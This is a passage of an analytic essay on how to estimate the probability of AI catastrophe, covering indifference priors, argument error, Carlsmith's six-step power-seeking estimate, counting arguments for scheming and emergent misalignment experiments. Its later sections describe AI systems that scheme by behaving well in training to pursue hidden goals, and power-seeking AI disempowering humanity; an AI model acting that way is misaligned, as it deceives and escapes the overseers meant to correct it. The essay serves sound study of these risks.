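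The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example in 1889. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. Bertrand asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random is longer than a side of the triangle.

- **Equal weight to every endpoint.** Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the other end lands between the two opposite corners, which is a third of the circle. The chance is 1/3.
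- **Equal weight to every distance from the centre.** Pick a radius and let the chord cross it at a right angle, at any point along its length. The chord is longer than a side if it crosses in the half nearer the centre. The chance is 1/2.
- **Equal weight to every midpoint.** Let the middle of the chord fall anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its middle lands inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

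All three methods follow the principle, and someone who knows nothing about how the chord was drawn has no reason to prefer one over another. That person would have to give the same event three different probabilities, which is incoherent.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the problem has one answer. If somebody throws long straws at the circle from far away, moving the circle slightly or changing its size should not affect the result, and only a probability of 1/2 meets this requirement. But his solution depends on a symmetry in how the chords are produced, and nobody has found a similar symmetry in the ways AI development could go.

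The same problem arises when someone lists the possible outcomes of AI and gives each an equal probability. The estimated risk changes with the list, even when no one has learned anything new about AI. If the outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the risk is 50%. It falls to 33% if there are three outcomes: nobody builds superhuman AI, somebody builds it and things go well, or somebody builds it and it causes a catastrophe. Splitting the catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control raises the risk back to 50%.

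In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) finds the same problem in a more careful model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. In their model, humanity has four ways to survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban the research, powerful AI could have goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

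Grossi then points out that some ways of overseeing AI would rely on other AI systems with good goals, and so would not work if developers had already failed to give AI good goals. Splitting oversight equally into methods that need such AI and methods that do not cuts its chance of success from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk to 9.4%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which amounts to a ban on the research, raises the risk to 10.4%.

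The list may also be incomplete. The usual way to allow for this is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which says that the truth is something not yet on the list. In Grossi's example, a 50% chance that humanity survives in some unlisted way halves the original 6.25% risk to 3.1%. If the catch-all instead contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability, or even a range, and so probably none for the total risk.

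How the list is set up matters even more than its length. Any one of the four ways to survive is enough, so each new one lowers the risk. Someone could instead list four things that must all go right, such as developers training AI well and governments controlling its misuse, and give each a 50% chance. Humanity would then have a 6.25% chance of survival, or a risk of about 94%. Equal weights therefore cannot justify a high or low prior without a separate argument for the list. The same problem applies to arguments that count the possible goals of an AI system.

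### A presumption against extraordinary claims

Another option is to give any extraordinary claim a very low probability until strong evidence supports it. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends this approach against people who doubt every particular story of AI doom but still feel that the total risk must be at least 1%. The essay argues that probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The essay also argues that past scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

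The essay is right that no rule of probability sets a minimum of 1%. But the chance of 20 heads is tiny only because we know that the coins are fair and do not affect one another. If somebody glued them together, all facing the same way, the chance would be 50%. The safeguards against an AI catastrophe might be more like the glued coins if a single mistake could defeat several of them. If large systems push probabilities towards 0 or 1, that is a reason to expect an extreme answer, but not a low one. The history of slowdowns is better evidence, though it does not show how capable AI will be when its progress slows.

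People also have to decide which claim is extraordinary. Someone who thinks of past technologies will find it extraordinary to claim that the next one will kill everybody, while someone who thinks of humans hunting mammoths will find it extraordinary to claim that people will keep control of machines far more capable than themselves for as long as those machines exist. A presumption against extraordinary claims can therefore strengthen either view, depending on which reference class a person already had in mind.

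### Starting high and starting low

Garfinkel, in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, notices this difference in how people argue about AI. Some seem to start with a probability of catastrophe near 50% and ask for reasons to lower it. They treat safety as the claim that needs evidence, asking how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low probability and ask for reasons to raise it. Existing arguments and evidence can move either group only so far, so their estimates end up far apart.

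Garfinkel also explains how an estimate can stay fairly high even if the person who holds it thinks further investigation would probably lower it. Suppose somebody hears a plausible argument that something threatens humanity, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. They should think a full investigation has a 90% chance of reassuring them, as later experience did with the fears about overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers can investigate climate change with tested models and records of past temperatures, but they have much less evidence of this kind about AI, so the estimate stays at 10%. Keeping it there is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a 10% chance that the estimate would rise to 100% and a 90% chance that it would fall to zero average out to 10%.

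It is unclear whether 10% is the right starting estimate. One commenter says that many ideas provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat", and that about 99% of them would later look implausible. If the probability falls to 1% for those ideas and rises to 100% for the rest, the starting estimate should be about 2%. Another commenter thinks 50% "might not be unreasonable" for a technology more powerful than humans. They too disagree about the reference class, since the first considers alarming ideas in general and the second considers only technologies that could overpower people.

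### Who has to make the argument?

The philosopher David Thorstad defended a low prior in December 2025 while criticising a common argument for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. People who make this argument say that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make a risk worth acting on. Thorstad objects that they often just assign the 1% without offering much new evidence. He thinks claims that are implausible to begin with need extensive argument before they get a probability that high. His main example of such a claim is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. He counts the claim that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term as another.

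Part of his case rests on arithmetic. Anyone can invent claims about the future, such as that everybody will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most 100 such claims can have a probability of 1% each. People could invent far more than 100, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Many versions of the time of perils hypothesis also combine several claims, and the combination cannot be more probable than its least probable part. The claims are that risk is now 10–20% per century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years.

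Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticised, replied that his essay explained how expected value works and did not argue for any particular probability. He said that reasonable people can disagree about which claims are implausible. In his view, someone who treats their own priors as correct by default and expects the other side to do all the arguing is "stacking the deck". He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions very implausible, such as his apparent certainty that people will not settle other star systems within two thousand years.

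In the earlier essay *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell divides his belief among several approaches, including ones based on humanity's record of survival, expert opinion and the fate of earlier human species. He considers any probability from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for an existential catastrophe from any cause this century, and leans towards 1%. He calls these "basically made-up numbers".

Thorstad's arithmetic does put a burden on anyone who tells a detailed story about how AI will destroy humanity, because each extra detail makes the story less probable. But the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 covers every way this could happen, and many small probabilities can add up to a large one. The opposite claim also covers many possible futures, so we can't divide the probability between the two claims by counting stories. The carols are also a poor comparison, because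 nobody is trying to bring that future about, whereas several companies are trying to build AI more capable than people.

Chappell is right that neither side can claim its view as the default. However, his approach also needs defending, because someone has to choose which models to include and how much weight to give each. A model, whether pessimistic or optimistic, should not get a weight of 1% just because someone has proposed it.

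In a debate, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change the other person's mind, but anyone forming their own estimate has to justify it. The more extreme the estimate, the more justification it needs. This also applies to low estimates. Giving a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% is a strong claim about the future, because it means giving 999 to 1 odds that it will not happen.

Reference classes alone can support estimates of the risk of extinction by 2070 that fall roughly within Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. An estimate of one in a million would need a further argument, such as a good reason to think that AI can never become powerful enough to kill everyone. To reach an estimate of 90%, someone who starts at 1 in 6 needs arguments and evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 45, and someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs a ratio of about 90,000.

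## How should the chance that an argument is wrong enter the estimate?

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can reach a high estimate only through arguments. Arguments are sometimes wrong, whether they conclude that AI is dangerous or that it is safe, so an estimate has to allow for argument error, the possibility that the reasoning behind it is flawed. The formula for this is simple, but one of its terms is very hard to estimate.

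### One in a billion becomes one in a million

Suppose a report concludes that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader wants to know the overall chance, which also takes into account the possibility that the argument is unsound.

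Let X be the catastrophe, A the claim that the argument is sound, and ¬A the claim that it is not. Exactly one of A and ¬A is true, so the two ways in which X could happen add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The chance that two claims are both true is the chance of one of them times the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms, and writing "|" for "given", produces the formula that Ord and colleagues use:

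P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

In their example, the report's figure for P(X|A) is one in a billion. They suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, which is nearly all of the total risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

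The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers would still go unretracted, because journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a serious problem.

The chance that an argument is wrong matters most when the estimate is tiny. Suppose somebody is 90% sure of an argument that AI can never become powerful enough to kill everyone, and would put the risk at 5% if the argument were wrong. Their overall estimate should be about 0.5%. To get down to one in a million, they would have to be 99.998% sure of the argument.

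### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may leave out something important, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. The chance that the argument is sound is then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

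History has examples of each. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate its age and got only 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out what one form of lithium would do. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

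The chance that an argument contains an error can be much larger than the risk it estimates, as a safety study of a particle collider in New York shows. Physicists calculated that the collider had a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year of creating a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

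Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom reported a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived (an "anthropic shadow"). Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the earlier one, at less than one in a trillion per year. Finding a flaw in an argument does not by itself show that the risk is high, because the conclusion may still be true.

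In arguments about AI risk, the calculation is usually the part least likely to be wrong, since it often consists of multiplying a few numbers. The theory and the model are much less certain. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that very capable AI systems tend to seek power, and a 70% chance that their model of how companies would build and use such systems is right. Even with a 99% chance that the arithmetic is correct, the whole argument has only about a 55% chance of being sound.

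A second argument helps if it could be right when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Arguments about AI often share assumptions, such as that future systems will pursue goals, so a second argument usually reduces the chance of error by less than this.

### Why the prior returns

Allowing for argument error also lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note. Suppose an argument puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 95%, and someone gives it a 50% chance of being sound. If they would put the risk at 1% without the argument, their estimate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 48%. The table also shows estimates for a more worried person and for an argument that puts the risk at 0.1%.

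| Risk if the argument is unsound | Estimate after half-trusting an argument for 95% | Estimate after half-trusting an argument for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 0.55% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 15% |

Doubting an argument pulls a person's estimate towards P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is unsound. This is roughly what they would believe if they had never heard the argument, which is their prior adjusted for everything else they know. It need not be 50% or any other neutral value. Two people can therefore agree about an argument, including how far to trust it, and still end up 14.5 percentage points apart. They cannot learn what the risk is if the argument is unsound by studying the argument further.

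The probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, P(X|¬A), can differ somewhat from the prior, depending on why the argument fails. If it fails because AI systems turn out to be easy to control, the risk should fall, but if it fails because it describes the wrong route to disaster, the risk may hardly change.

The prior also limits how much a consistent person can trust an argument before examining it. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% but agrees that it would be 95% if the argument were sound. They can then give the argument at most about a 0.105% chance of being sound, because anything higher would imply a risk above 0.1%. To raise that chance to 50%, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 950, which means the argument would have to be 950 times as likely to pass their checks if it were sound as if it were not. Few people can check an argument about future AI that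 reliably. A sceptic who reads one such argument and gives it a 50% chance of being sound probably had a prior above 0.1% to begin with.

### Carlsmith's six steps

An argument is easier to examine if its author divides it into steps and gives each one a probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which humanity loses control of AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. These systems can make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

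Each probability in the table is conditional on all the claims above it being true. The last column gives quick estimates by Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thinks Carlsmith's total is much too low.

| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 85% |
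| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

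Carlsmith rounded his result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He had never treated the 5% as precise. In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explains that low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

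The 5% is also not a p(doom), because it covers only futures in which all six claims are true. The argument-error formula shows what is missing. If A now means that all six are true, then P(X|A) is 100%, P(A) is 5%, and

P(X) = 5% + 95% × P(X|¬A)

The last term covers every other way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that does not fit his six claims, such as a system somebody builds out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. A full p(doom) would also include deliberate misuse and routes nobody has thought of. If P(X|¬A) were 10%, this term would add 9.5 percentage points, almost twice as much as the six claims together.

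### Do many steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like this one tend to come out too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying them gives 1.6%. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a post that reproduces Yudkowsky's text, notes that Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of winning once Trump had passed four of the six stages. Prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74% at that point.

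A forecaster who multiplies probabilities has to use the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver kept imagining the weak candidate he had originally expected. A Trump who had already won four stages would have been a much stronger candidate.

An estimate can be far too low if it treats related steps as independent. Suppose a danger requires six steps to go wrong, and there is a 50% chance that the problem is hard. Each step has a 90% chance of going wrong if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Overall, each step has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the true chance that all six go wrong is about 27%, because once the first step has gone wrong, the problem is probably hard. The chance for the second step is then 82%, and the chance for each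 later step, given that all the earlier ones went wrong, is about 90%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares adds that people like to look reasonably uncertain about every step. If that keeps their probabilities near 50%, then *n* steps will produce a total near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it comes more from this habit than from the evidence.

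Soares also shows how the same habit could produce a high estimate. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Multiplying chances of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if one of the conditions fails, so the calculation exaggerates the danger. His objection is fair, but it also applies to any list of steps that catastrophe is supposed to need.

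Carlsmith's main defence of splitting a claim into steps is that some outcomes require many things to happen. For example, nobody should give a high probability to being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Refusing to split up such a claim would only hide how much it requires. A commenter in *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* adds that good forecasters often split up a question because people tend to go from imagining a diplomatic quarrel to imagining a war without asking how often each stage leads to the next. However, the longest chain the commenter remembers using had four steps.

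Carlsmith also produced a three-step version, which again gave about 5%. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent.

The table suggests that most of the disagreement is about AI, and that the number of steps matters less. Soares's estimate is 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so the extra steps lower it by only 8 points. Carlsmith's total would rise from 5% to 27% if he kept four of his numbers and adopted Soares's for just two claims: that safe systems are much harder to build, and that AI systems' power-seeking would grow until humanity lost control.

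Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people often forget to update on earlier steps as they go down a list. Carlsmith suggests the best remedy, which is to add a separate step for any common cause that would make several steps go wrong together. Very rapid AI progress could be such a cause, and so could general incompetence in governments and companies. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account.

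### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) bases its model on four safeguards that could save humanity: technical barriers, a ban, harmless goals and oversight. Each has a "survival story", a future in which that safeguard is the one that saves us.

Grossi explains that this is a version of the Swiss cheese model, which safety researchers use to study accidents. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when a hazard passes through every slice. The result depends heavily on the chance of failure assigned to each safeguard. The 6.25% risk came from assigning each a 50% chance, but the risk would be 66% with a 90% chance and 0.01% with a 10% chance.

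The three philosophers do use conditional probabilities, so their formula is correct. Grossi objects that someone who knows nothing about the safeguards cannot simply put 50% into it, because the safeguards depend on one another. He compares them to two boat companies that might rescue a castaway. If the second company would probably learn about the castaway from the first one's crew, its boat is much less likely to come when the first company has no boats nearby. Oversight that relies on well-behaved AI depends on an earlier safeguard in the same way, which is why Grossi's estimate rose when he split oversight up. His argument is a version of the multiple-stage objection that gives a specific reason to expect the failures to occur together.

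Grossi also argues that trying one safeguard can weaken another. Suppose a frightening accident leads governments to ban advanced AI research, and funding disappears. If somebody builds a very powerful system anyway, people may have only outdated methods for controlling it. Suppose also that oversight alone would fail 50% of the time. If governments attempt a ban that has a 10% chance of working, and the attempt raises oversight's failure rate to 80%, the chance that both fail is 72%, which is higher than the 50% risk without the attempt. If the ban instead had a 50% chance of working, attempting it would reduce the risk to 40%.

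The survival model can include this effect if its user chooses the probabilities with a failed ban in mind. But it does not distinguish a ban that fails from one nobody attempts, so it cannot show whether attempting one is wise.

### Does uncertainty about the steps lower the risk?

Carlsmith gave a single number for each step, although he was unsure of every number. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that accounting for this uncertainty makes a low risk much more likely. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a similar set of six steps, assuming somebody invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

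Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Bates's headline figure, a special kind of average, was 1.6%.

The results are lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the total is still 1.3% if the sixth step is certain.

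Bates concludes that "means are misleading", using a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The mean does mislead in that case, because they wanted to know the chance that there are none, and the mean number of civilisations doesn't show it. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained 10 billion civilisations or none, the mean would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none.

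For AI, however, each of the 5,000 results is already a probability, and the overall chance of catastrophe is their ordinary mean. Bates instead converted each probability to odds and took the geometric mean, which is the 5,000th root of the product of all the odds.

Combining probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds can give the wrong answer. In one urn 1% of the balls are black, and in another 50% are. A fair coin toss decides which urn a ball is drawn from. The chance of a black ball is the average of 1% and 50%, or 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%, and anyone who took bets on black at that price would lose money on average.

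If Bates's results describe worlds we might be living in, the overall risk can't be 1.6%. With a 5% chance of a world where the risk is at least 50%, the overall risk is at least 2.5%, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when several people have forecast the same event, because it gives more weight to the difference between 1% and 0.01%. But each of these 5,000 forecasts randomly combines answers from different people, so nobody actually made any of them, and the link between one person's answers is lost. Somebody who thinks AI is hard to control is likely to give high probabilities to several steps, but random mixing combines these with other people's low ones. The table shows how much each choice affects the result.

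| How the survey answers are combined | Geometric mean of the odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from different people mixed at random | 1.6% | just under 10% |
| Each person's six answers kept together | 2.3% | about 17% |

Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average and the mixing. Being unsure about the steps is not in itself a reason to expect a low risk.

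Bates's practical advice, which does not depend on the 1.6%, is to find out whether the risk is high or low by studying the steps that people disagree about most. In the survey, the biggest gap was over whether AI that had gained dangerous power would go on to disempower nearly everyone. The average answer was 57% among all respondents and 76% among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert. Carlsmith and Soares are also furthest apart on this step, at 40% and 95%.

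## What do gaps in our understanding of deep learning do to confidence?

Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that safe AI systems are much harder to build than ones that look safe but would seek power, while Soares gives 90%. A good theory of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, could narrow this gap by predicting what kind of system a given training process produces. Nobody has such a theory, so people have argued from general principles instead. They also disagree about whether their ignorance should make them more worried or less.

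### Many solutions fit the same data

A neural network has adjustable values, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers usually train it by gradient descent. They measure the network's error on some examples, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. A large network has so many weights that a vast number of settings fit the training data equally well but can give different outputs on new inputs.

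The same thing happens in a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, whose output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a correct output of 5. Every pair of weights with *a* + 2*b* = 5 fits the data perfectly.

| Weights (*a*, *b*) | Output on the training example (1, 2) | Output on a new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
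| 5, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| −5, 5 | 5 | −5 |

If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and takes small steps, it ends at the first row. The second input is twice the first, so each step changes *b* by twice as much as *a*. If it starts at the second row, it stays there, because the error is already zero. Both rows fit the training example equally well, so the result depends on the starting point and the procedure.

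This is an example of inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It plays roughly the same role as a prior does for a person using Bayes' rule. School algebra is enough to work out the bias when there are two weights, but nobody can work it out for a network with a trillion.

Estimating AI risk requires predicting how an AI system will act when it first has a real opportunity to take power. The system may have behaved well throughout training, but developers cannot safely include such an opportunity among the training examples. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a network's average error will fall as it gets larger and sees more data, but two networks with the same average error could act differently given that opportunity.

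### The counting argument for scheming

An AI schemes when it behaves well in training or tests so that it can pursue hidden aims later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train a system that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. Much of the case for worrying comes from a counting argument.

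Suppose developers reward an AI system for collecting gold coins. If the system does well without scheming, its goal must be gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training might help it gain the power to achieve that goal later. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to good performance without scheming. If training picked at random among the goals that earn high reward, it would probably pick a schemer's.

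Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not accept it, because training does not pick goals at random. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but factories still build cars. In his toy example there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of goals remaining. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to find a non-schemer, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. The numbers are invented, and the example works only if something in training favours non-schemers. Carlsmith suggests that something might, because a schemer has to work out when to behave and when to defect, and this effort may lower its performance.

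He finds a vaguer version more convincing. He argues that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and nobody has a strong reason to think training avoids them, so scheming deserves substantial probability. He calls this the "hazy counting argument" and admits that it is unprincipled and informal.

He explains the difference with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Weighting every restaurant equally gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food, while weighting every cuisine equally gives 33%. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes will probably want an answer between the two, because the number of restaurants seems to matter but doesn't settle the question.

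### The same count would rule out learning

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions. They argue that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalize.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. Nearly all of these functions are useless on other problems. One picked at random has a 1 in 19,999 (0.005%) chance of getting any new problem right, but networks trained on such problems do far better.

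Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained a network to do well on its training data and badly on everything else, which showed that networks can represent the bad solutions. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on the training examples and below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network gave 98.5% accuracy on new examples, although there were many bad solutions close to the one it found.

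Under a uniform prior over functions, evidence about one problem gives no information about any other. In the addition example, someone who starts with this prior and sees 992 correct answers must still treat all 19,999 possible answers to the next problem as equally likely. A method that learns at all must have a strong inductive bias, so counting every function equally cannot describe any training method that works.

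Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their number and Carlsmith's happen to match the starting points of the hypothetical sceptic and pessimist, though both estimates are for scheming, not catastrophe.

Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about how networks behave would have been right to give overfitting (memorising the examples without learning the pattern) a substantial probability, even though it turned out not to happen. He also argued that the success of deep learning lowers the chance of scheming only if the bias that prevents overfitting also works against schemers. Similarly, if Bob goes golfing in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not which food he likes.

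This second point seems right. An overfitted model gives wrong answers to new questions of a familiar kind, and a schemer would answer those questions well. Belrose and Pope have a strong case against the strict counting argument. But defeating an argument for 25% does not by itself justify 0.1%, which would require positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope believe that what researchers know about inductive biases points that way, and Carlsmith said he would rather see that evidence developed than argue further about counting.

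### What should be counted?

Evan Hubinger, who has used counting arguments himself, replied to Belrose and Pope that functions are the wrong thing to count. Many different settings of the weights produce the same function, and far more settings may produce a simple function than a complicated one.

A rough calculation, based on an example from the same debate, shows how. It treats a network as a computer with 8 million bits of memory. If the network memorises its training data in a table that takes up half the memory, the other 4 million bits can have any values, so there are 2^4,000,000 versions of the table. A general rule that takes only 1,000 bits leaves 7,999,000 bits free, so it has 2^3,999,000 times as many versions as the table. A random choice among the memory contents that fit the data would therefore almost certainly generalise.

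This count gets overfitting right, but what it implies about scheming depends on the length of the programs. Every extra bit a solution needs halves its share. A schemer can have a very simple goal, which takes fewer bits, but it also needs to work out how good behaviour now will serve that goal later. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning counts against schemers more than the simple goal helps them, partly because both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts such as honesty and human values. Several people in the debate also pointed out that it is unclear how well the comparison with computer memory fits real networks.

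In 2026, a critic compared the approach to Bertrand's problem of the random chord, in which three reasonable ways of spreading probability evenly give three different answers. A future AI system will be enormously complicated, and describing it only by its goal is like flattening the globe onto a map. The share of AI systems that are friendly may depend on how people describe them as much as Greenland's apparent size depends on the map, and on some maps Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

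One commenter answered that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any map, unless whoever drew it put in very specific information. The critic replied that of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces AI systems that leave people alive. The critic still thinks counting gives some evidence, but that this evidence weakens as the thing counted gets further from how developers train AI.

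Counting goals also assumes that an AI system has a goal that is separate from the rest of it. Belrose and Pope doubt this, because they think a trained network is a bundle of habits that different situations trigger, and that a "goal" is people's shorthand for the pattern. Carlsmith objected that people have explicit goals that explain what they do. For example, someone books a flight to New York because they want to be there. If AI systems come to plan in the same way, their goals will be real enough for scheming to make sense. Whether they will depends on what training produces, and we don't have a theory that predicts that.

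### Two surprises

Deep learning has repeatedly surprised the people who study it, most famously by how well its models generalise. For decades, the standard textbook view was that a model with more adjustable values than data points would fit the noise in its data and fail on anything new. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks memorised them. This showed that the networks had enough capacity to overfit, yet the same kinds of networks did well on new photographs when trained with the correct labels. Researchers then found cases of "double descent", where the error on new data first rises as a network gets larger or trains for longer, and later falls again.

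It is now much less of a mystery why large networks work well on new data. The usual explanation is that they can represent complicated solutions but have a bias towards simple ones. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that established statistical theory can account for the results if simplicity is judged by the solution instead of the number of weights. But the explanation came years after the networks worked. It covers average accuracy on familiar kinds of data and does not identify which aims count as simple for a network.

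The second surprise is emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models extra training on code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also became toxic in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code came with an educational purpose.

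Later experiments found the effect with other training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models whose extra training was about medicine, finance or sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned.

Extra training may make a model misaligned even without harmful examples. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports extra training on two harmless sets of preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. An AI judge rated 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, compared with about 4% in an earlier experiment with insecure code. These low rates can't be compared directly with the 27% to 35%, because the models and prompts were different. But they suggest that some of the effect comes from extra training of any kind weakening a model's earlier safety training, rather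 than from the model picking up bad intentions.

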